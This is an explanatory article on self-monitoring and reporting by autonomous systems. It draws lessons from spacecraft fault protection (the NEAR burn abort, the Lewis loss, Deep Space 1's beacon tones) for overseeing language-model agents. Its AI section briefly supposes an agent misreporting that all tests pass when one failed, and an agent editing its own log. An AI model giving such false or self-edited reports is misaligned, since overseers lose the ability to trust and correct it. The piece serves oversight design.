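# What an autonomous AI agent should monitor and report about its own internal state

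## What self-monitoring is and why overseers depend on it

A self-monitoring machine measures its own condition while it works and reports the results to the people responsible for it. Engineers have long built self-monitoring into spacecraft, power grids and communications networks, and AI agents now need it too. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking its own actions. Some AI agents work for hours with no person watching. Their overseer, meaning the person, team or system entitled to inspect, correct or stop them, cannot watch every step. The overseer therefore relies on what the designers arranged for the agent to measure and send about its internal state, such as its remaining resources, faults, current plan and confidence.

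Voyager 1, which has travelled farther than any other human-made object, illustrates this dependence. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that the team operating the spacecraft learned on 14 November 2026 that it had stopped sending science and engineering data. Its radio still worked, and Dunn (2026), in *NASA's Voyager 1 phones home from an awe-inspiring one light-day away*, reported that the carrier signal, the radio wave that normally conveys the data, kept arriving.

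The missing engineering data are an example of telemetry, the measurements that a system sends to its overseers about its own condition, such as temperatures and voltages. The carrier signal works more like a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows only that something is still running. In the summer of 2026, the Voyager team switched some devices off and others on to save power while keeping the propellant from freezing (Foust, 2026, *Light-day journey*). The thrusters need that propellant to keep the antenna pointed at Earth. Without telemetry, the team cannot tell directly whether the propellant is still warm enough. The carrier would fade only after the thrusters had failed and the antenna had drifted away from Earth.

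### Faults, monitors and responses

Engineers distinguish between several words that everyday speech treats as interchangeable. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft guide for spacecraft designers, defines a fault as a physical or logical cause that explains a failure. An anomaly is unexpected performance, which may not be caused by a fault. Voyager 1's missing data are an anomaly, and in November 2026 engineers were still looking for the fault. The fault behind a similar anomaly, which began in November 2023, was a single failed memory chip that had corrupted about 3% of the memory in the computer that prepares data for transmission. Readable data did not return until 20 April 2024, according to Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026).

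A monitor compares a measurement with what the designers expect and raises a flag when the two differ. A response is whatever the machine then does by itself. The most general response puts a spacecraft into safe mode, a simple and stable configuration in which it stops its work, protects itself and waits for instructions. Engineers call the monitors and responses together fault protection.

### Why controllers cannot simply watch a spacecraft

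Distance is the most obvious obstacle. A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where Earth and Mars are in their orbits, according to NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*. For Voyager 1, the delay reached 24 hours on 18 November 2026. Controllers wait through this delay twice, once for the news to reach Earth and once for a command to reach the spacecraft. Suzanne Dodd, Voyager's project manager, said that diagnosing anything takes at least two days, as Foust reports.

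Some faults develop much faster than that. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives an example from Cassini, a probe that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operated in orbit around Saturn. If a valve failed to close after the spacecraft had pressurized its fuel tanks, the pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading arrived on Earth, because Cassini's signals took well over an hour to get there. Even perfect telemetry would have reached the controllers too late for them to prevent the failure.

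Antenna time is also scarce. Distant spacecraft communicate with Earth through the Deep Space Network, which has 14 working antennas at three sites around the world. More than 40 missions share them, according to *Revitalizing the Deep Space Network to Support NASA's Growing Space Exploration Program*, from NASA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). A 2023 OIG audit found that demand exceeded supply by as much as 40% at times. Crewed spacecraft take precedence, but there is no priority list for the rest, so mission managers negotiate the schedule with one another months in advance. Over the five years of requests that the auditors examined, missions including Voyager 2 received 8,500 to 15,000 fewer hours of tracking time than they had requested.

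The load on NASA's Deep Space Network also varies. During the Artemis I flight around the Moon in late 2022, several science missions, including the James Webb Space Telescope, had their transmissions cut or delayed. The network worked better during the crewed Artemis II flight in 2026, as Ars Technica's *After nearly breaking, NASA's Deep Space Network "worked well" on Artemis II* (2026) describes.

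Even with unlimited antennas, people would still have to review the data. Morgan considers continuous monitoring from the ground impractical, partly because of the cost of the network and of staffing a control room around the clock. Diagnosis also takes time, because operators have to compare the hundreds of data products in a telemetry stream with archived readings and design documents to work out what went wrong.

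Because of these limits, JPL's general rule is that a spacecraft should handle by itself only the faults that people on Earth could not practically handle, or could not handle in time. The ground team handles the rest, and in both cases it diagnoses the fault and restores normal operations. Engineers say that the ground is "in the loop" when people on Earth must decide before the spacecraft acts.

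### What a language-model agent is

A language-model agent makes its decisions using a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, and that developers train on enormous collections of writing. A model on its own can only write, so developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in other software. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and defines the agent as the model plus the harness. Other writers call it "scaffolding", which in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers both the tools an agent uses and the code that connects them to the model.

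Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The harness sends the model the task and a list of the available tools. The model writes a request to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the text so far and calls the model again. The model then writes a request to change a line and rerun the test, and the harness does both. This loop continues until the model writes that the job is finished or the harness reaches a limit. Nobody has to approve the individual steps unless the developers have set the harness to wait for a person at some point.

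At each call, the model has only its training and the text that the harness supplies. The context window is the maximum length of that text. A job of several hours can easily produce more file contents, error messages and notes than the window holds, and the harness then has to drop or summarise the older material. An instruction from the first hour can disappear this way. The remaining text may not show that it is gone, which makes the loss hard for the agent to notice.

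Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Where the developer makes the chain of thought visible, an overseer can read it for clues about the agent's plan. But it is still text the model produced, and reading it is different from inspecting the underlying computation.

Finally, an agent can hand work to other agents. *The rise and fall of Fable* (2026), a blog post about programming with these systems, explains that one of the agent's tools accepts a written prompt and starts a subagent, which performs the subtask. The first agent typically gets back a result and never sees the steps that led to it, so it depends on the subagent's report much as the human overseer depends on the first agent's. Such delegation is common enough that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes it in the definition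 of an AI agent.

### Speed, volume and human attention

Data from a software agent may reach its programmer in milliseconds, and the harness can store every step at little cost. The overseer of a language-model agent can therefore have a nearly complete log of what the agent did, but finding the time to read it is difficult.

Agents have been working for longer stretches. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reported that the longest periods of uninterrupted work by the company's programming agent, Claude Code, had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45. By July, Silas Alberti of the software company Cognition was describing a newer model, Claude Fable 5, as the first he would trust to leave running overnight. He was quoted in a customer story in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), so the remark is advertising as well as testimony. According to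 a second story in the series, on the Japanese company Rakuten, human judgment had become the constraint, with agents running around the clock in every part of the business.

Code review, in which someone reads a proposed change to a program before it takes effect, offers firmer evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers did not get any faster, and the company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review. The study covers a single firm, and its figures count finished changes. An agent may take hundreds of steps to produce one such change, and people probably look at a much smaller share of those steps.

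Handing the reading to another AI system may not relieve the people involved. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) compared how much reviewers used AI with how much difficulty the volume of work gave them. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes that difficulty. However, they are correlations, and interviews suggested that some reviewers may have turned to AI because they already had too much to read. Somebody also has to decide whether to believe the automated reviewer's reports.

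### Three sources of information about an agent

An overseer in any setting has three places to look. One example of an overseer is a nurse who telephones once a day to check on a patient recovering at home from an operation.

- The patient's thermometer reads 39 degrees. This is a measurement by a separate sensor, and the patient's opinion of her own health has no effect on it.
- An electronic pill box stores the time of each opening. This is a record: a log of what someone did, written by something she does not control.
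- On the telephone, the patient tells the nurse that she feels well and has taken every dose. This is a self-report, a statement about her own state or conduct that she composes herself.

The thermometer, the pill box and the patient can each mislead the nurse. The thermometer shows a fever but not its cause. The pill box would show the same entry if the patient opened the lid and threw the tablet away. Only the patient can say where it hurts, but she may forget, misjudge her condition or want to sound healthier than she is.

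Spacecraft controllers work mainly with sensor readings and logs. Morgan's requirements include an error log detailed enough for the ground team to reconstruct what fault protection did after an anomaly. But a spacecraft's sensors are only partly independent, because their readings pass through its own computers. A chip failure on Voyager 1 in 2023 damaged no sensors but left the team without readable data for five months.

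For a language-model agent, the harness can measure elapsed time, money spent and how full the context window is. It can also log every tool call and its result, but if the agent has permission to edit the log, the log becomes closer to a self-report. The agent's progress messages, closing summary and written reasoning are all self-reports. Overseers often want to know whether the agent has misunderstood its instructions, or how sure it is of a result. No routine instrument measures either of these, so overseers tend to rely on the agent's own account, which is not always accurate.

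### Questions to ask of any agent

We can compare machines as different as a space probe and a programming agent by asking four questions. What did the system measure about itself? What did it send, given that sending and reading reports both take resources? Who could act on the report in time? What happened when the report was missing or wrong?

The last question is often the hardest to answer, because silence has many possible causes. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Voyager 1 lost communication for 48 hours in October 2026 and then resumed sending data by itself. Another gap began in November, and when NASA gave an update on the 27th, almost two weeks later, the team was still trying to diagnose it. Controllers could not tell from the missing data alone whether this gap would also end by itself.

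A wrong report may not prompt anyone to investigate, as a missing one would. If an agent writes that all tests pass when one has failed, its message looks exactly like a true one, so the overseer has to check the harness's log or rerun the tests to find the error.

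## Spacecraft fault protection and the NEAR engine abort of 1998

Spacecraft designers must decide before launch which readings the onboard computers will check, how bad a reading must be to count as a fault, and how the spacecraft will respond. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Fault Protection* (1995), a short guide that draws on the Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini missions, gives one group's answers. NEAR, a probe that another laboratory sent to the asteroid Eros, shows that fault protection can save a spacecraft and still leave its operators unable to explain what happened.

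### From a measurement to a flag

Fault protection begins with a measurement, such as the pressure in a fuel tank. The guide recommends direct measurements over values calculated from other readings. Each monitor has a threshold beyond which the designers treat the condition as abnormal.

As Morgan explains, many monitors count consecutive abnormal readings and request a response only when the count reaches a set number. Engineers call this a persistence filter. It prevents a momentary disturbance from triggering a response and can leave time for a different monitor to detect the fault first.

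Suppose that electrical noise pushes a healthy sensor's reading above its limit 1% of the time. A computer that takes one reading a second and reacts to every high one would raise about 860 false alarms a day. If it reacted only to five high readings in a row, the chance that any particular five are all wrong would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, and a false alarm would occur about once every 320 years.

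The drawback is that real faults take longer to flag. A fault that pushes every reading over the limit now takes five readings to raise a flag. A fault that pushes only half of them over takes far longer, because each normal reading resets the count to zero. On average, it would take 62 readings, or about a minute, to get five high ones in a row.

The one-in-ten-billion figure also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong reading does not make the next more likely to be wrong. Real errors often come in runs, because a loose connection or a long vibration can spoil many readings in a row. Suppose the sensor is wrong 1% of the time overall, but each wrong reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The chance of five wrong readings in a row is then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about one in 150.

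The Jet Propulsion Laboratory guide requires independent detections that agree before any response that would do serious harm if a faulty sensor triggered it, for example by using a lot of fuel or cutting the radio link. But two copies of the same sensor are not fully independent. *Effective Fault Management Guidelines* (Hogan, 2009) points out that redundant units share an environment, so a solar flare that blinds one camera-based sensor can blind its backup too. Identical units also share any mistake in their design or software. One remedy is to use a different kind of instrument for the same job, such as a magnetometer alongside a sensor that looks for the Earth.

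The guide also suggests that telemetry include a "high water mark" for each monitor, which measures how close the monitor is to raising a flag. If a healthy spacecraft comes close to a limit, engineers can then check whether the limit is right before it causes trouble.

### Tiers of response and safe mode

When a monitor flags a fault, the spacecraft should generally try the mildest remedy first. The guide calls for several levels of response, in order of increasing severity. A subsystem such as the power supply handles faults that affect only itself, and the main computer handles faults that spread further.

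Morgan follows one such fault through Cassini, which drew its electricity from three nuclear generators. Suppose that one of them shorts out:

1. The power subsystem detects that the voltage has stayed below its threshold for the required time.
2. It isolates all three generators, turns off everything inessential, restores the voltage and switches the essential equipment back on, including the main computer.
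3. It sets status flags that tell the main computer what kind of event has occurred.
4. The main computer reads the flags, reconnects the generators that still work and puts the spacecraft into safe mode.

Most responses also disable themselves after their final action, because a false alarm could otherwise make them repeat forever. The exception on Cassini was the response to a long silence from Earth. A timer counted down from several days, and every command from the ground reset it. If it reached zero, the software treated the spacecraft as unable to receive commands. The spacecraft would enter safe mode, wait 15 hours for a command, and then swap one piece of radio equipment after another, pausing for five to seven hours each time. This cycle would continue until a command got through.

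The Jet Propulsion Laboratory guide lists three aims for safe mode, in order of priority: a safe state for the hardware, an uplink so that the spacecraft can receive commands, and a downlink so that it can send data. The order matters when a damaged spacecraft cannot achieve all three. The uplink comes before the downlink because controllers can help only a spacecraft that receives commands, and a command may repair it even if it cannot transmit. The downlink can be very simple. The later probe Deep Space 1, for example, could report how urgently it needed attention with one of four radio tones.

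The safe state has to last at least two weeks without help. The spacecraft must not restart any non-critical work that the response cancelled, since its controllers may not yet know why the work stopped. The guide also requires that entering safe mode because of a false alarm not endanger the spacecraft. Designers do not always achieve this. On the Mars rover Spirit, a protective response kept a fault going.

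Recovering from even a harmless safe mode takes time. The European Space Agency's *Solar Orbiter prepared for worst case scenario* explains that the software restarts with only its most basic functions, and people on Earth then have to find the cause and restart everything else, including the scientific instruments. A safe mode during the probe's closest approach to the Sun, its busiest period, would severely disrupt observations. It would also be more dangerous than usual, because the probe tilts its solar panels away from the intense heat and so has less power to spare.

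### Stopping safely or carrying on

According to Hogan, the purpose of fault management is to let a spacecraft keep operating, or reach a safe state, when something fails. A fail-safe design stops and protects itself, like a lift whose brakes grip the rails when a cable breaks. An airliner that can continue its flight after losing one engine is fail-operational, because it keeps doing its job despite the failure.

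Stopping is usually the better choice for a spacecraft drifting between planets, where it can wait for instructions, but it can be the worse choice during an event that has to happen on time. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory guide gives the example of orbit insertion, when a spacecraft that shuts down its engine may fly past its destination and never return. For such critical events, the guide puts completion above the safety of the spacecraft and allows controllers to disable some monitors beforehand so that a false alarm cannot interrupt the event.

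Designers therefore have to choose function by function and phase by phase. They also have to decide which faults can wait for a person.

### The timing rule and Parker Solar Probe

A spacecraft should act by itself when irreversible harm would occur before people on Earth could prevent it. Their response time is the sum of the signal's travel time to Earth, the time they take to understand it and choose a command, and the command's travel time back.

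The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's guide calls for onboard protection against any fault that needs action within two weeks of detection, which is far longer than a radio signal takes to travel between Earth and the spacecraft. The spacecraft must also be able to stay in its safe state for two weeks, in case the ground takes that long to act.

Parker Solar Probe, which NASA launched in August 2018 to fly through the Sun's outer atmosphere, has much less time. A shield keeps its instruments at about 29 °C while the temperature outside reaches about 1,370 °C. Without the shield between it and the Sun, the probe would stop working within tens of seconds. A radio signal takes about eight minutes to travel between the probe and Earth, so even an instant reply would arrive about 16 minutes after the problem began. *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space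 Systems* (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019) explains that the probe cannot contact Earth during many of its passes near the Sun.

Near the Sun, the probe's attitude sensors, which measure the direction in which it points, sit behind the shield, according to MathWorks' *Aiming Parker Solar Probe at the Sun with Simulink GNC Software*. So the probe also carries "solar limb sensors", which are made for close range and detect only the Sun's edge. When light falls on one of them, the probe has begun to tilt out of the shield's shadow. Sources disagree about how many it carries. NASA's *FM Peer Review Day 2* (2013), slides from a design review, lists four sensor heads, while the supplier, Redwire, counts seven.

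The slides describe a two-tier response. The first trace of sunlight on a sensor produces a yellow warning, and the guidance software tries to correct the pointing without entering safe mode. This keeps the software and its connections running, which avoids a restart at a critical moment. If the sensors detect a larger tilt, an orange warning puts the probe into safe mode. In 2013, the designers had not yet decided what angle would trigger the orange warning.

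Jones and colleagues describe a probe that must control its attitude, the angle of its solar panels and its cooling system without interruption, even in safe mode. In the terms above, the probe is fail-safe in its scientific work and fail-operational in its pointing. Nine critical faults can each trigger one of its three safe modes. Seven of them, including the orange warning, concern heat and power and trigger the mode that protects the solar panels and their cooling. A computer that restarts too often triggers a standby mode, and a long silence from Earth triggers a mode that tries to restore contact.

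To find the faults in advance, the engineers listed how each part could fail and the effects of each failure. For this mission, they also asked whether and how each failure could let sunlight reach an unprotected part of the spacecraft. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this method misses failures that do harm only in combination, because it treats each item separately.

### A false alarm on the way to Eros

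A combination of errors nearly ended the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR) mission. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the spacecraft and operated it for NASA. On 20 December 1998, almost three years after launch, the spacecraft was due to fire its main engine for 15 minutes to change its speed by 650 metres per second. This was the largest burn needed to catch up with the asteroid Eros and enter orbit, but the engine shut down within a fraction of a second.

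The shutdown was a false alarm. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), the investigation board's final report, explains that the software stopped any burn in which sideways acceleration exceeded 0.10 metres per second squared, because this could mean that the engine was pushing the spacecraft off course. But this engine always started with a jolt, and on that day the jolt probably exceeded 0.15 metres per second squared. The software averaged four readings before comparing the result with the limit, but at 100 readings a second this covered only about 0.04 seconds, which was too short to smooth out the jolt.

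The sensors had correctly measured a real movement, but the limit was too low. The board thought the software should have ignored the accelerometers during ignition, or at least filtered their readings more heavily or used a higher limit.

The team had seen a similar jolt in the main engine's only earlier firing, in July 1997. *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance* (Santo, 2002) reports that the team could not explain the reading and took it for a measurement error. Santo, the mission's system engineer, called it luck that the first firing had not also ended in safe mode. The spacecraft was 10% heavier then, so the jolt stayed under the limit. A high water mark is meant to reveal this kind of near miss, but someone still has to investigate why the value was so high.

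Stopping the burn should have done little harm, because the mission's planners had prepared a second attempt for the next day and further options after that. A fail-safe design was therefore reasonable, but the script of commands that ran after an abort also contained an error.

### Twenty-seven hours without contact

NEAR normally turned using reaction wheels, heavy flywheels inside its body. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the spacecraft turns in the other. During a burn, small thrusters took over. The script should have handed control back to the wheels afterwards, but the command to do so was missing. The version the team used in 1997 had included it, and Hoffman and colleagues could not establish when or why it disappeared.

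As NEAR turned to point its solar panels at the Sun, the thrusters gave it more spin than the wheels could quickly absorb, and it overshot. Controllers on Earth lost its signal 37 seconds after the abort. When the panels were still not facing the Sun after five minutes, the software moved the spacecraft to its lowest and simplest safe mode.

NEAR's standard remedy for excess spin was a "momentum dump", in which thrusters fire to remove it. The thrusters first had to warm up for 30 minutes, but the warm-up took 37 because of another error. The software could treat a wheel turning at its maximum speed as if it were standing still, so the calculated spin looked acceptable for a moment and the timer reset. The board called bad data marked as good "a known deadly failure mode for any control system".

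The first dump ended normally, but the thrusters stayed powered for a few more seconds. Because of the missing command, the control software immediately used them to turn the spacecraft back to the Sun, which added spin again. A second dump began and ran past its 300-second limit, so a protective rule switched to a backup control computer. This restart should have ended the problem because it restored the normal settings, including control by the reaction wheels.

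The episode continued for almost eight more hours. NEAR performed 15 dumps in all and switched control computers five times. The designers had limited the number of switches to keep the spacecraft from swapping computers indefinitely. After the fifth switch, however, no rule cut short a dump that lasted too long. One later dump lasted more than 1,000 seconds, and most of the lost fuel was probably used during this period.

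Meanwhile, the solar panels pointed away from the Sun for long periods. About 59 minutes after the abort, the voltage fell so low that the spacecraft turned off equipment to save power. According to Santo, its transmitter then stayed off for 24 hours. This fits the priorities in the Jet Propulsion Laboratory guide, where a safe state for the hardware comes first and the downlink last.

Controllers knew almost nothing of this. NASA's *NEAR Rendezvous Burn Aborted* (1998), a set of notices from those days, shows that the team believed the spacecraft had aborted its burn and entered safe mode. That was correct, but it did not account for the fuel running down. At 5:20 p.m. Eastern time the next day, they were still trying to make contact.

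They succeeded at 8 p.m., 27 hours after losing the signal. NEAR was stable, with its panels facing the Sun and its battery fully charged. According to the timeline Hoffman and colleagues reconstructed, its last dump had ended about 18 hours earlier. It had used 29 kilograms of fuel, about a sixth of its supply. That was enough to change its speed by 96 metres per second, but the thrusters had pushed it in many directions as it tumbled, so the net change was only 12 metres per second.

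The timing rule shows why controllers on Earth could not have managed the emergency. A signal from NEAR took 20 minutes and 42 seconds to arrive. If controllers had responded immediately to the first news of the abort, their command would have reached the spacecraft after 41 minutes, when the first dump was nearly over and the low-voltage shutdown was 18 minutes away. The board credited fault protection with preventing the battery from draining completely, but added that the same actions may have prolonged the recovery.

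NEAR photographed Eros as it flew past on 23 December, and a make-up burn on 3 January 1999 put it on course to reach the asteroid again. It entered orbit in February 2000, 13 months late and with little fuel to spare. The board judged that without the error in the script, NEAR would probably have recovered in time to use one of its backup burns and enter orbit on schedule.

A test would have exposed that error, but the team had simulated only a successful burn on its most realistic simulator, not an aborted one. When engineers simulated aborts afterwards, every run showed the disastrous effect of the script. Fault protection had done what it was programmed to do. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's guide does not usually require protection against design errors or operator errors, and its minimum standard covers only faults that occur one at a time. NEAR came from a different laboratory, but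 its case shows how much such assumptions leave out, because a badly chosen limit, a missing command and a misread wheel speed all took effect within the first hour.

### The missing evidence

Nobody knows why the dumps continued after the restart. The low-voltage shutdown had turned off NEAR's recorders, whose memory needed power to hold its contents, and this erased the detailed history of thruster firings, sensor readings and the spacecraft's movements.

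The investigators had to rebuild the sequence of events from fragments in the memories of other computers, such as partial lists of commands and the highest and lowest values of selected measurements, which took about six weeks. They then ran 128 simulations over seven months, and a separate team inspected the software and found 17 errors. From this work, Hoffman and colleagues could explain roughly the first 47 minutes. After that point, the simulated spacecraft recovered quickly, but the real one did not.

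All three of NEAR's gyroscopes, which sense rotation, had entered a coarse backup mode with noisy output. The noise could have made the spacecraft appear to spin faster than it did, triggering needless dumps. The investigators reproduced the repeated dumps in a simulation, but only by adding seven to ten times as much noise as anyone had measured on the real gyroscopes. The simulated spacecraft also did not settle down until an operator reduced the noise, whereas NEAR had settled by itself, with quiet periods of up to two hours between groups of dumps. The lost recordings might have confirmed or ruled out this explanation.

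Because of the gap, accounts differ even on whether the thrusters were damaged. The board concluded from the January burn that firing cold had not damaged any of them. Three years later, Santo reported that the small thrusters had been noticeably less efficient throughout the time in orbit, and thought cold starts during the tumbling were the likely cause.

Preserving evidence was already an established aim when this happened. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory guide, published three years earlier, says a spacecraft should record engineering data before, during and after any response, preferably including the measurement that triggered it. It also says the response should not overwrite diagnostic data.

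NEAR was designed to record which protective rules it executed and the data that triggered them, and these records made the partial reconstruction possible. The operations team lost other evidence because it had not cleared important data buffers before the burn, and afterwards it overwrote some memories and failed to copy others to Earth. Two months later, one of the suspect computers restarted without warning before anyone had copied its memory, so the chance to recover evidence from it was also lost.

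Hoffman and colleagues accepted that NEAR had to turn off its recorders to balance its power, but they objected to the design. They recommended either memory that keeps its contents without electricity or a rule that the recorder loses power last. They also proposed a shortened telemetry format for emergencies, containing only the data needed to explain the problem.

These measures would be a small burden compared with the risk of leaving a fault unexplained. NEAR had to fly for another two years with a fault that its operators could not fully explain, and the board warned that the mission could not survive a repeat. NASA's *Contour Mishap Investigation* describes a case with even less evidence, in which a probe disappeared in 2002 during an engine burn for which the mission had arranged no telemetry.

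### Lewis and the cost of waiting

Unlike NEAR, NASA's Lewis satellite was in low Earth orbit, where the signal delay is negligible and people could have intervened. But its operators were resting when intervention was needed, and the satellite was lost in August 1997.

The Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board (1998) traced the loss of Lewis to a flawed safe mode and poor monitoring. The contractor, TRW, employed only one crew of controllers to save money. Two days after launch, the crew lost contact with Lewis for two orbits, then found it pointing the wrong way with its battery partly drained. They restored it to safe mode, watched it for four hours, and began a rest period of about nine hours. Elsewhere the board says Lewis went untended for 12 hours.

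TRW had specified that safe mode should keep the Lewis satellite stable for 72 hours. A simulation had run for about twice that long without trouble, but it left out the small imbalance that real thrusters can have. In safe mode, Lewis relied on a single gyroscope that could not sense rotation around the axis pointing at the Sun. A slow spin that no monitor could detect built up around that axis. When the spin began to spread to the other axes, the thrusters fired repeatedly to correct it.

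Lewis had a rule against excessive thruster firing, which shut down one set of thrusters and then the backup set when it also fired too much. This saved fuel but left nothing to control the satellite, which turned until its solar panels were edge-on to the Sun. A year later, NEAR's rules had the opposite fault and eventually stopped limiting the dumps, so the spacecraft wasted fuel but could still recover.

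Ground stations were available when the Lewis satellite went into a flat spin, but nobody was at work to use them. By the time the crew discovered the problem, the battery was 72% discharged. At the next contact, about five minutes long, it was 82% discharged. The crew sent three commands to slow the rotation, two of them wrongly addressed, and never heard from the satellite again.

When the recorder on the Lewis satellite would not play back its data from the launch, the ground crew chose not to switch to the backup because that would have erased the data. They were much less cautious about the satellite itself. They did not declare an emergency, which would have brought in more ground stations and more people, although the Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board considered any of several early anomalies serious enough to justify one.

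## Deep Space 1: reporting urgency with four radio tones

The Lewis satellite began to spin while nobody was monitoring it, and no alarm called its operators back to work. In 1999, NASA tested a way for a spacecraft to signal when it needed attention, so that people would not have to keep checking on it. The test used Deep Space 1, a probe launched on 24 October 1998 to try out 12 new technologies, including an ion engine, which produces very little thrust but can run for much of a flight.

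In the Beacon Monitor experiment, onboard software assessed the probe's health and selected one of four radio tones to tell the ground how soon to make contact. *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor*, by Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues, describes the practice they hoped to replace. Controllers downloaded performance data daily or several times a week, and engineers spent a lot of time studying readings that usually showed nothing wrong. New missions also had to pay for their antenna time, which gave them a reason to use less of it.

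### What the four tones meant

| Tone | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working as expected, and the ground does not need engineering data. | |
| Interesting | Something notable but not urgent has happened. Make contact when convenient. | A device has reset itself to clear an error. |
| Important | Make contact within a certain time, or the spacecraft's condition may worsen or data may be lost. | The memory is nearly full, or non-critical hardware has failed. |
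| Urgent | A critical part has failed and the spacecraft cannot recover by itself. Make contact immediately. | The mount that aims the ion engine is stuck. |

JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations*, a short account for the public, gives example deadlines. One tone might mean that the spacecraft needs contact within a month, and another within a week.

The signal was simple enough to detect with a smaller antenna than telemetry would need. *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, explains that each message was a pair of tones, one above and one below the probe's usual radio frequency. The spacing between the tones identified the message, from 20 kilohertz for nominal to 35 kilohertz for urgent. A receiver on Earth split the listening time into short intervals, corrected for frequency drift, and added the intervals together so that a faint tone stood out from the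 noise. If none of the four tones rose above a threshold, the receiver reported no signal.

The designers wanted the tone system to work for very weak signals with 1,000 seconds of listening. A choice among four messages carries two bits, so at that pace the link would deliver one bit about every eight minutes.

### A request, not a small amount of telemetry

DeCoste and colleagues describe the tone as a command that the spacecraft sends to the ground, and they insist that it is not a tiny piece of telemetry. They warn that anyone who thinks of it as telemetry can easily argue that "a little more telemetry is better", and that the routine downloads will then return.

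The urgent tone means that engineers should contact the spacecraft immediately, but it does not identify the cause. A failed power unit and a stuck engine mount would produce the same tone because engineers would respond to either by first making contact. If the spacecraft sent a battery voltage instead, an engineer would have to decide whether it mattered. With the tone, the software makes that judgment, and people on Earth cannot check it until they have made contact and downloaded some data.

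An event's urgency can also change during a mission. Sherwood and colleagues give the example of a device resetting itself. Early in the flight, this might deserve the "urgent" tone because nobody expected it or fully understands its consequences. Later, when engineers know the device better, the same reset might deserve only the "interesting" tone. The probe stored the tone for each event in a table, so controllers could change it without rewriting the software.

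The prototype ground system was meant to send an email for a routine event, page someone for a significant one, and perhaps place a synthesized voice call for an emergency. Someone had to acknowledge every notification, and DeCoste and colleagues suggested that a fully automatic system could work through a list of team members until one replied. But the Deep Space Network could not yet provide antennas on demand, so a team member would still have had to request a session by hand.

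The tones were especially useful for a probe with an ion engine. If fault protection put Deep Space 1 into standby, the mission's name for safe mode, the engine would stop. The probe could lose only a few weeks of thrust and still reach its target asteroid. With one telemetry session a week, the team might not learn for several days that the engine had stopped, but a short tone session between downloads could reveal it sooner.

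### Summaries for the people who respond

After making contact, engineers on the ground needed to find out what had happened since the last session. The probe could not store every reading from that period, and sending them all would have taken too long, so the Beacon Monitor software prepared a summary that would fit into one session of four to eight hours.

The summary included snapshots, which recorded every channel (one stream of readings, such as a battery's temperature) at long intervals, such as every 15 minutes. Snapshots showed roughly how the spacecraft was doing, but a brief fault could begin and end between two of them.

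The software recorded such events as "episodes". When a reading crossed a limit, the software saved more frequent data from that channel and from others probably related to the cause. This data started some minutes before the crossing, because the cause of a fault usually comes before the alarm. The probe sent an overview first, then the episodes, and then the snapshots, so a session that ended early would still deliver the most useful data.

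Each episode held only ten samples, two minutes apart, which the flight team found too sparse. The designers had chosen the long interval in case one channel kept triggering episodes and filled the telemetry buffer. For the next version, they planned 20 samples, six seconds apart, and a cap on the number of episodes per channel. Without a cap, false alarms from a noisy sensor could crowd out the record of a real fault.

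### Limits that change with the activity

The Beacon Monitor software first worked out what the probe was doing, such as cruising, thrusting or manoeuvring, and then applied the limits for that activity. A motor current that is normal while the engine runs may be a sign of trouble when the engine is off. A single pair of limits would have to be wide enough for every activity, so a fault during a quieter one could stay within them.

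This required more from the engineers who set the limits. When the team requested limits, the engineers generally supplied one set and said to use it for every activity. DeCoste and colleagues recommended introducing the system to engineers early in mission design and using it during ground tests.

The experiment also tried limits learned from data. A program called ELMER (Envelope Learning and Monitoring using Error Relaxation) used a statistical network, trained on readings from normal operation, to set upper and lower bounds that could move as conditions changed. For example, solar panels cool as a probe moves away from the Sun. Fixed limits wide enough for the whole journey would accept a panel that was much too cold for its current distance. Learned limits can follow the gradual cooling and flag a sudden departure from it.

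When the team ran ELMER on 81 days of recorded data, its limits followed the temperature of the solar panels far more closely than the fixed limits did. In another ground test, it detected a heater that had switched on unexpectedly when the panels turned away from the Sun, although nobody had described that situation to it. But because ELMER learns only from the data it gets, it may learn a fault as normal if the fault is already present during training. Fault protection on Deep Space 1 continued to rely on fixed limits.

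### What the tests found

The tones worked well as radio signals. Between January and April 1999, an antenna at Goldstone in California picked up all four, and in the first test the receiver needed five minutes to detect them. In three tests in April, the onboard software set the tone and the engineer on the ground did not know which to expect. The receiver identified the tone correctly each time, though it was always the "interesting" tone.

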